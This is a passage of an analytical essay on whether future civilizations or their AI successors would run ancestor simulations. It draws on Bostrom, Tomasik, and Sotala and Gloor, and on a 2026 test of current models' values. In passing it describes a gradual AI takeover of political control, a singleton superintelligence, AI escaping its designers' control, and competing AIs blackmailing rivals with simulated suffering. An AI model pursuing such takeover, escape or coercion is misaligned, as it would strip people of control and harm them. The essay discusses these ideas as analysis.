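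If the owners share the 10^85 operations equally, each has 10^75. An owner who uses a trillionth of a trillionth of that to simulate history can run 10^15 ancestor simulations. If one civilization in ten matures and only one mature civilization in a million contains such an owner, there are still 100 million simulated histories for every original. Thomas similarly describes Bostrom as claiming that our descendants could run enormous numbers of simulations with negligible resources and "even on a whim".

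Yudkowsky remarks that people who stop working after earning a million dollars don't prevent Elon Musk from existing. He means that some AI will be ambitious even if others are easygoing. The same reasoning applies to simulating history, which one enthusiast could do even if billions of other people found it boring.

An enthusiast would not need to own much computing power at first, either. *Convergence and Compromise* imagines a multimillionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. He can get most of them with a small fraction of the world's wealth, because most owners would rather have his money. Someone who wanted to simulate Caesar's Rome could buy computing time in the same way.

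Trade could also reduce the number of simulations. People who object to them could pay the enthusiasts to stop, similar to the essay's prediction that a minority who care about digital beings will pay others to treat those beings better. But the objectors would have to make a deal with every enthusiast, and the payments would encourage other people to threaten to run simulations. According to the essay, threats of this kind could undo much of the benefit of trade.

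Forethought describes a way that many owners could end up using their resources as a single owner would. Suppose a million people each own a galaxy, which they can fill with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something everyone values a little, such as civilizations of flourishing people. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of the shared good, so acting alone, they all choose the simulations. But if they all agree to switch, there will be a million galaxies of the shared good, which each person considers a thousand times better than one galaxy of their own simulations.

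Ancestor simulations could replace the self-simulations in this example. An enthusiast who valued them a thousand times as much as the shared good would happily give them up as part of the agreement. A society could then refrain from running them without banning anything or losing its interest in history.

Forethought also works through an example with $100 trillion and ten billion people. It adds personal wants, such as food and shelter, that weaken as people satisfy them.

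| Who decides | Personal wants that weaken | Simulations of themselves | Goods everyone values |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Acting together eliminates the self-simulations, but each person still spends $100 on personal wants, down from $400. If curiosity about the past weakens as it is satisfied, like hunger, some people will keep paying for ancestor simulations. The agreement is also hard to maintain, because each person does best by not contributing while everyone else does. Forethought thinks taxes are the most reliable solution, but a tax that took 99 percent of every owner's computing power would still leave an enthusiast with far more than they needed for ancestor simulations.

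Coordination could even increase the number of ancestor simulations. If nearly everyone placed a little value on restoring the dead, they could adopt it as a common goal, and people who would never have pursued it alone might together devote most of their resources to it.

### What share ancestor simulations might get

Tomasik tries to estimate how much of the future's conscious experience will be in ancestor simulations. He wants to know whether altruists should help people now or try to influence the distant future. If simulations of our period are common, helping people now does good in many of them at once.

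He thinks the share of computing resources that goes to simulating planets on the verge of space colonization could be close to 100 percent or below 10^-15. For his calculation, he assumes that ancestor simulations of all kinds get about one ten-thousandth of future experience. He thinks this is probably too high, but he is estimating an average, which a small chance of a large share can raise a great deal. For example, a 0.05 percent chance that our descendants devote 20 percent of experience to ancestor simulations is enough to bring the average to one ten-thousandth. He guesses that 1 percent of those simulations cover the period just before space colonization, so simulations of that period get about one millionth of future experience.

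Even at the low end of his range, a share of 10^-15 of the 10^85 operations would be enough to run 10^34 complete histories. If one civilization in ten matures, simulated histories outnumber original ones once mature civilizations run more than ten simulations each on average. Ten simulations would take only one part in 10^48 of a mature civilization's operations.

Tomasik suggests that simulators might want only a limited number of runs for research. Even then, the share of computing power they used could be large enough to matter, since a study of 9,900 histories takes about one part in 10^45 of that power.

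Tomasik replies to critics that it seems unreasonable to be confident that the share of computing power used for ancestor simulations is extremely close to zero. That would be a good reply if the share were equally likely to fall anywhere in a wide range of small numbers. But a civilization with no use for ancestor simulations will use none of its computing power on them, so the chance that the share is exactly zero needs its own estimate. Tomasik's average doesn't give us that estimate, because in his example the average would be the same even if there were a 99.95 percent chance that our descendants never ran an ancestor simulation.

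## How the values of AI successors affect the answer

Whether a mature civilization has any use for ancestor simulations depends on the wishes of whoever controls its computers, which may be an AI system or people who rely on one for nearly everything they do. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik suggests that AI could take over gradually. Machines might first become valuable trading partners, then put humans out of business by being more productive, and finally gain enough political influence to control the world.

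An AI in control could also stop dissenters, who have weakened every explanation of abstention so far because a few of them can run enough simulations to matter. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argue that a superintelligence could prevent almost any outcome if it became a singleton, the one highest authority in its world. Nobody could then run ancestor simulations unless its values allowed them.

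### AI that serves many people

If AI systems instead carry out the wishes of anyone who asks, people who feel curiosity, nostalgia or grief could act on it without any technical skill. If one person in a million asks for a single replay of history, a civilization of ten billion people runs 10,000 replays. If one civilization in ten matured, and only one in a thousand of those (f_I) ran simulations at this rate, there would be as many simulated people as unsimulated ones.

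Games could add many more conscious people. Sotala and Gloor point out that a player today may kill thousands of computer-controlled opponents in one game, so if these opponents were conscious, they could vastly outnumber the players. They have fantasy warfare in mind, which wouldn't count as an ancestor simulation, but a game that replayed real wars with whole populations might count as one.

A helpful AI might also reduce the number of complete histories by offering people much smaller simulations, which would satisfy most of them. AI systems might refuse to simulate people who suffer, just as today's models refuse some requests. If they all refused, the effect would be like a ban, at least until somebody retrained one of them. If they didn't refuse, this outcome would probably give the highest f_I of the four, because it leaves the most people free to decide whether to run simulations.

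### AI that enforces one morality

A singleton that enforced a moral code could prevent all ancestor simulations in its civilization. But if the code included a duty to restore the dead, the AI might devote a large share of its computers to simulating the past, and no citizen could stop it.

Enforcement therefore makes behavior uniform within each civilization, but different civilizations can still enforce different codes. If one enforced code in a hundred calls for simulating history, f_I is 1 percent, and each of those civilizations needs to run only a thousand histories for simulated people to equal unsimulated people in number. The second possibility requires nearly all the codes to agree on not simulating history.

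An AI might also pursue a slightly wrong version of what its designers wanted. In one of Tomasik's examples, the designers want it to create huge numbers of simulated human lives, but it saves computation by leaving out detail, and the simulated people develop mental disorders. Tomasik thinks this kind of accident is most likely when designers get an AI's goals close to human values but fail to keep control of it. An AI with random goals would almost never create simulated humans by mistake. The simulated people in the example needn't live through anything like our history, but records of real lives would be an obvious model for them.

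### AI with goals unrelated to humans

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* predicts that superintelligent AI will be indifferent to our well-being by default. Such an AI would not care about its makers' past for its own sake and would have no moral objection to recreating it. It would simulate people only if the results helped it achieve another goal, such as preparing for the rivals discussed earlier.

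Sotala and Gloor add two other uses for simulations. An AI might study human psychology by putting simulated people in various situations, though this would have little practical use once no humans were left to influence. It might also replay the evolution of life to find the "Great Filter", whatever step prevents most planets from producing a civilization that spreads through space. Tomasik suggests that the AI could investigate part of this question without involving conscious people, by recreating the chemistry and temperature of other planets in a laboratory and seeing whether life emerges.

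Tomasik also compares how much suffering two kinds of AI might cause, using numbers he describes as made up. The table shows the sources of suffering most relevant to simulations, in arbitrary units.

| Source of suffering | Uncontrolled AI | AI with human-inspired values |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments and scientific simulations | 80 | 60 |
| Extreme projects, such as vast numbers of painful simulations | 10 | Not listed |
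| Simulations that people value for their own sake | Not listed | 100 |
| Simulations of nature for environmentalists | Not listed | 3 |
| Sadists with access to computing power | Not listed | 15 |

Tomasik estimates that the AI with human-inspired values would cause about twice as much suffering from these sources, although he expects it to experiment more humanely. This is mainly because it would run simulations that people would enjoy or value, which an AI with random goals would have no reason to run. The estimates cover many kinds of suffering, so we can't use them to predict the number of ancestor simulations. But they illustrate why replacing human values with alien ones would probably lower f_I, even though it would also remove moral objections to running the simulations.

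Indifferent AIs that find a use for simulating people could still run many simulations each, which would make N_I high, but it is uncertain how many would find such a use. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow modeled agents with randomly chosen preferences, and his results support only a weaker version of the common assumption that almost any goal gives an AI reason to gather resources and study its rivals.

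### Several AI powers in competition

If several AI systems share power, a ban on ancestor simulations is harder to enforce, and one system that allows them is enough for the civilization to count toward f_I. If ten systems each have an independent 10 percent chance of running ancestor simulations, the chance that at least one does is 65 percent.

Competition also changes why AI successors would run ancestor simulations. Sotala and Gloor describe arms races and similar traps in which competitors must give up some of what they value or lose to others that do. A power in that position would have few resources for nostalgia or art, but it would keep any simulations that helped it predict its rivals. It might even create conscious simulated people and threaten to mistreat them, to blackmail an opponent that cares about suffering. These pressures would make simulations more strategic and probably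 less historical. If simulating a complete history takes microseconds, however, even a hard-pressed power could run one for sentimental reasons.

Mature civilizations may not all end up with the same kind of AI, and f_I is an average over all of them. Suppose that 99 percent end up under AIs that never simulate anyone. In the other 1 percent, AI serves many people, and half of those civilizations simulate a million histories each. If one civilization in ten matures, there are still 500 simulated histories for every original. So even if most kinds of AI abstain, simulated histories would outnumber originals unless the permissive kinds are extremely rare.

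### Norms shared across the universe

Bostrom's manuscript *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* describes how advanced agents might come to behave alike. The "cosmic host" is the entity or entities whose preferences and agreements prevail at the largest scale, which could include galactic civilizations, superintelligences, simulators or gods. Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists and may have norms, much as countries have the Geneva Conventions, though its members could also be independent or in conflict. A norm against ancestor simulations, which he doesn't propose, could provide the convergence that the second possibility requires.

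Civilizations might come to share norms by developing in similar ways. Some philosophers think that sufficiently enlightened minds come to want the same things. Alternatively, societies that can consult AI advisers and redesign their own minds may drift toward the same values wherever they start. Bostrom doesn't regard humanity's present disagreements as strong evidence against this, because the conditions in which people form their values are about to change profoundly. If the resulting values ruled out ancestor simulations, separate civilizations would choose not to run them without ever hearing of each other.

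Agents with different values could also coordinate by modeling one another, as in the acausal trade described earlier. A civilization that wanted to simulate its past might abstain if it expected that distant civilizations opposed to simulated suffering would do something it values in return. Bostrom adds that even enemies may want a common rule, as two countries at war may both wish an arbitrator would make them stop. Because this kind of convergence doesn't require moral agreement, it could include civilizations that see nothing wrong with ancestor simulations.

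However, this would work only if the agents care about events in places they will never reach and reason similarly enough to predict each other. A message between galaxies takes at least many thousands of years, and a distant civilization cannot inspect computers deep inside another's territory. Some advanced civilizations may also not care what others do, and even a few of them could run enough simulations that most people would be simulated.

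The content of the norms is just as uncertain. Bostrom's list of possible members includes simulators, and one of his main reasons for believing in a cosmic host is that we may be living in a simulation. If that is how we know about the host, at least one member runs simulations of people like us. He also suggests that the norms may let each civilization use part of its resources for its own purposes. Ancestor simulations take so little computing power that they would fit into almost any allowance, so the norms would have to forbid them specifically to prevent them.

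### Whether intelligence leads to shared goals

The usual objection to moral convergence among AI systems is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so more intelligence makes an agent better at getting what it wants without changing what it wants. Tomasik points out that maximizing paperclips seems silly to us, but that humans acting partly to release certain chemicals in their brains could seem just as silly in the abstract. If the thesis is true, a superintelligence could understand every argument against simulating a famine and still have no reason to care.

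Some philosophers reply that a fully rational agent must respond to moral reasons. Bostrom's manuscript is compatible with both views. He expects superintelligences to follow cosmic norms insofar as it is in their interest, but says that if the reasons to follow them are moral, compliance may depend on whether an AI has moral motives. The orthogonality thesis is therefore a much stronger objection to convergence through enlightenment than to convergence through bargaining, which also works on selfish agents.

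The thesis is also only that goals can vary, and the AIs that civilizations actually build might have very similar ones. Bostrom suggests that almost all failures of alignment produce similar goals, and nobody understands the mechanisms well enough to rule this out. Suppose most civilizations train AI by rewarding it, and an AI that goes wrong usually ends up wanting only a high reward. Such an AI would have no interest in the people of the past. If nearly every mature civilization ended up under one, ancestor simulations could be extremely rare even without any moral agreement against running them.

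Bostrom notes that two AIs that each want high reward for themselves don't want the same outcome, since neither benefits from the other's reward. They might fight over resources, but both could still be uninterested in the past.

Even if AI successors shared similar values, those values might lead them to simulate people. An AI that had learned to value human approval, for example, might create vast numbers of people who approved of it. For ancestor simulations to be rare, nearly every civilization would also have to fail to build AIs that served its people, since a few that succeeded could run enough histories to outweigh all the rest.

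Chance could undermine convergence even if there were only one mature civilization. Bostrom imagines that a quantum event with even odds decides whether a simulator ever exists. Normally, someone who knew this might put their chance of being simulated at about 50 percent. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, however, both outcomes occur in different branches of reality, and the simulated people in the branch with the simulator greatly outnumber everyone else. If an AI's values depended on similar accidents during its training, we could infer little about AIs in other branches from one in ours that chose not to run simulations. This reasoning depends on counting people across branches, weighted by how much of reality each branch represents.

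### What present AI models prefer

*ECL-pilled models write constitutions for ASI* (2026) tests how current models respond to the idea of a cosmic host. "ECL" stands for evidential cooperation in large worlds, the view that an agent should cooperate with distant agents that reason as it does. The models read 30 stories about possible futures and chose among protecting human welfare, reducing suffering, and following the host's presumed wishes.

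Without special instructions, Anthropic's Claude models mostly favored human welfare and OpenAI's GPT models favored reducing suffering. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was more open to the host than either, but put the host's wishes first only 18 percent of the time. A written constitution that expressed 90 percent confidence in the host raised that share to 35 percent, but changed Claude Opus 4.6's share by only 3 percentage points.

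In one story, a machine contained trillions of simulated agents suffering intensely. The constitution made several models less likely to follow the host's presumed wishes, because it also gave absolute priority to preventing severe suffering. One version of the Chinese model Qwen reasoned that nobody would trust a partner who tolerated torture, so keeping the machine running would destroy the basis for cooperation. Another version, which didn't reason before answering, chose to keep the machine running.

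Most of these results come from only three runs, and a choice in a story is weak evidence of what a superintelligence would do with real computers. Still, three companies that train on much of the same human writing produced models with noticeably different priorities, which is some evidence against the idea that similar origins lead to identical values. The later Gemini 3.1 Pro was closer to its competitors, though.

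### What suffering suggests about a simulator

If we are in a simulation, our world is evidence about who runs it. Facal compares this to the problem of evil, the question of why a good and all-powerful God would allow terrible things. The Lisbon earthquake of 1755 killed around 12,000 people, and no human caused it. A simulator who cared about the people inside would have had a strong reason to leave it out.

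Bayes' rule shows how much this evidence matters. It multiplies the initial odds that the simulator is indifferent by

P(our world | indifferent simulator) / P(our world | caring simulator)

Suppose a caring simulator would produce a world like ours with probability 0.01 and an indifferent one with probability 0.5. Observing our world then multiplies the odds that the simulator is indifferent by 50. Both probabilities are illustrative, and the conclusion depends heavily on them and on the initial odds. The table keeps the probability for an indifferent simulator at 0.5 and varies the probability for a caring one and the initial odds.

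| Initial chance that the simulator is indifferent | Final chance if a caring one makes our world with probability 0.01 | With probability 0.1 | With probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34% | 5% | 1% |
| 10% | 85% | 36% | 10% |
| 50% | 98% | 83% | 50% |

The probability that a caring simulator would produce our world might be higher than 0.01. *Theodicy and the simulation hypothesis* is only about whether our simulators could be good people, who don't cause substantial harm without a strong enough justification. That standard is much lower than perfect goodness. A commenter on *Our Reality* thinks that even an AI with good values might run a world like ours, because it could fake most of the suffering. Each of us can be sure only of our own pain, so a world with very little real misery could look the same from inside.

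Simulators could also have good reasons that we can't imagine. Simek (2025) discusses the religious version of this reply, skeptical theism, which questions whether we can judge how likely a good God would be to allow evil. If unknown reasons could lead a good creator to allow misery, they could equally lead a malicious one to allow happiness, an argument that *Skeptical Demonism* calls the reply's "evil twin". Someone who appeals to unknown reasons therefore can't use the good things in the world as evidence that its creator is kind.

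The figure of 0.5 for indifferent simulators may be too high. An AI that wanted to predict its rivals might simulate only a few laboratories and governments, or use models without conscious experience. If one in a hundred of its simulations contained people with lives like ours, both probabilities would be 0.01 and we could infer nothing about the simulator from our suffering.

The initial odds should reflect how many simulations each kind of simulator runs. Marginal Revolution's *Does the simulation have an evil or indifferent designer?* (2008) argues that good designers are at a disadvantage because ethical constraints make simulations harder to produce. Evil designers may be at a disadvantage too, since pursuing any intention takes resources. This would favor indifferent designers if everyone wanted to make as many simulations as possible. But caring successors may have more reasons to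 simulate humans. If they ran a thousand times as many human histories as indifferent ones, then even with the factor of 50, the chance that our simulator was indifferent would be only about 5 percent.

We would also expect suffering in an unsimulated world, where evolution operates without regard to anyone's welfare. Facal therefore argues that suffering makes the simulation hypothesis less likely, though how much less depends on the simulators. Suppose someone initially gives a 50 percent chance to being unsimulated, 45 percent to a caring simulator and 5 percent to an indifferent one, and thinks an unsimulated world would resemble ours with probability 0.5. With the original figures for simulators, the total chance of being simulated falls from 50 percent to about 11 percent. If the 45 and 5 percent are swapped, it falls only to 47 percent. The argument is therefore strong only if most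 simulators would be caring, which Facal defends by appealing to the widening of moral concern.

### Motives and scruples often go together

Successors who care about people have the most reasons to simulate human history. They may miss the dead, want to honor their ancestors or want to know what earlier lives were like. But they are also the most likely to be horrified by repeating events such as plagues. An indifferent AI would lack both these scruples and these motives, so it would have no reason to run the simulations unless the results had a practical use.

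AI successors that care about suffering might run histories without the worst of it, which would raise f_I but produce worlds kinder than ours. Others might inherit human curiosity and a taste for spectacle but little compassion. Sotala and Gloor mention Roman gladiator fights as a reminder that whole societies have enjoyed public cruelty. They also cite a more hopeful argument, that people are generally "not evil, just lazy" and tolerate factory farming because it is the most efficient way to produce meat. On that view, people would stop causing suffering once they had an easier way to get what they wanted, and many simulators might choose models without conscious experience for the same reason.

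Successors with human interests and weak scruples are the most likely to run faithful replays of history, including its suffering. They don't fit neatly into either the caring or the indifferent category, and unlike a paperclip maximizer, they wouldn't need a practical reason to run the simulations. The second possibility therefore requires that almost no mature civilization ends up under such successors, or that something other than compassion stops them.
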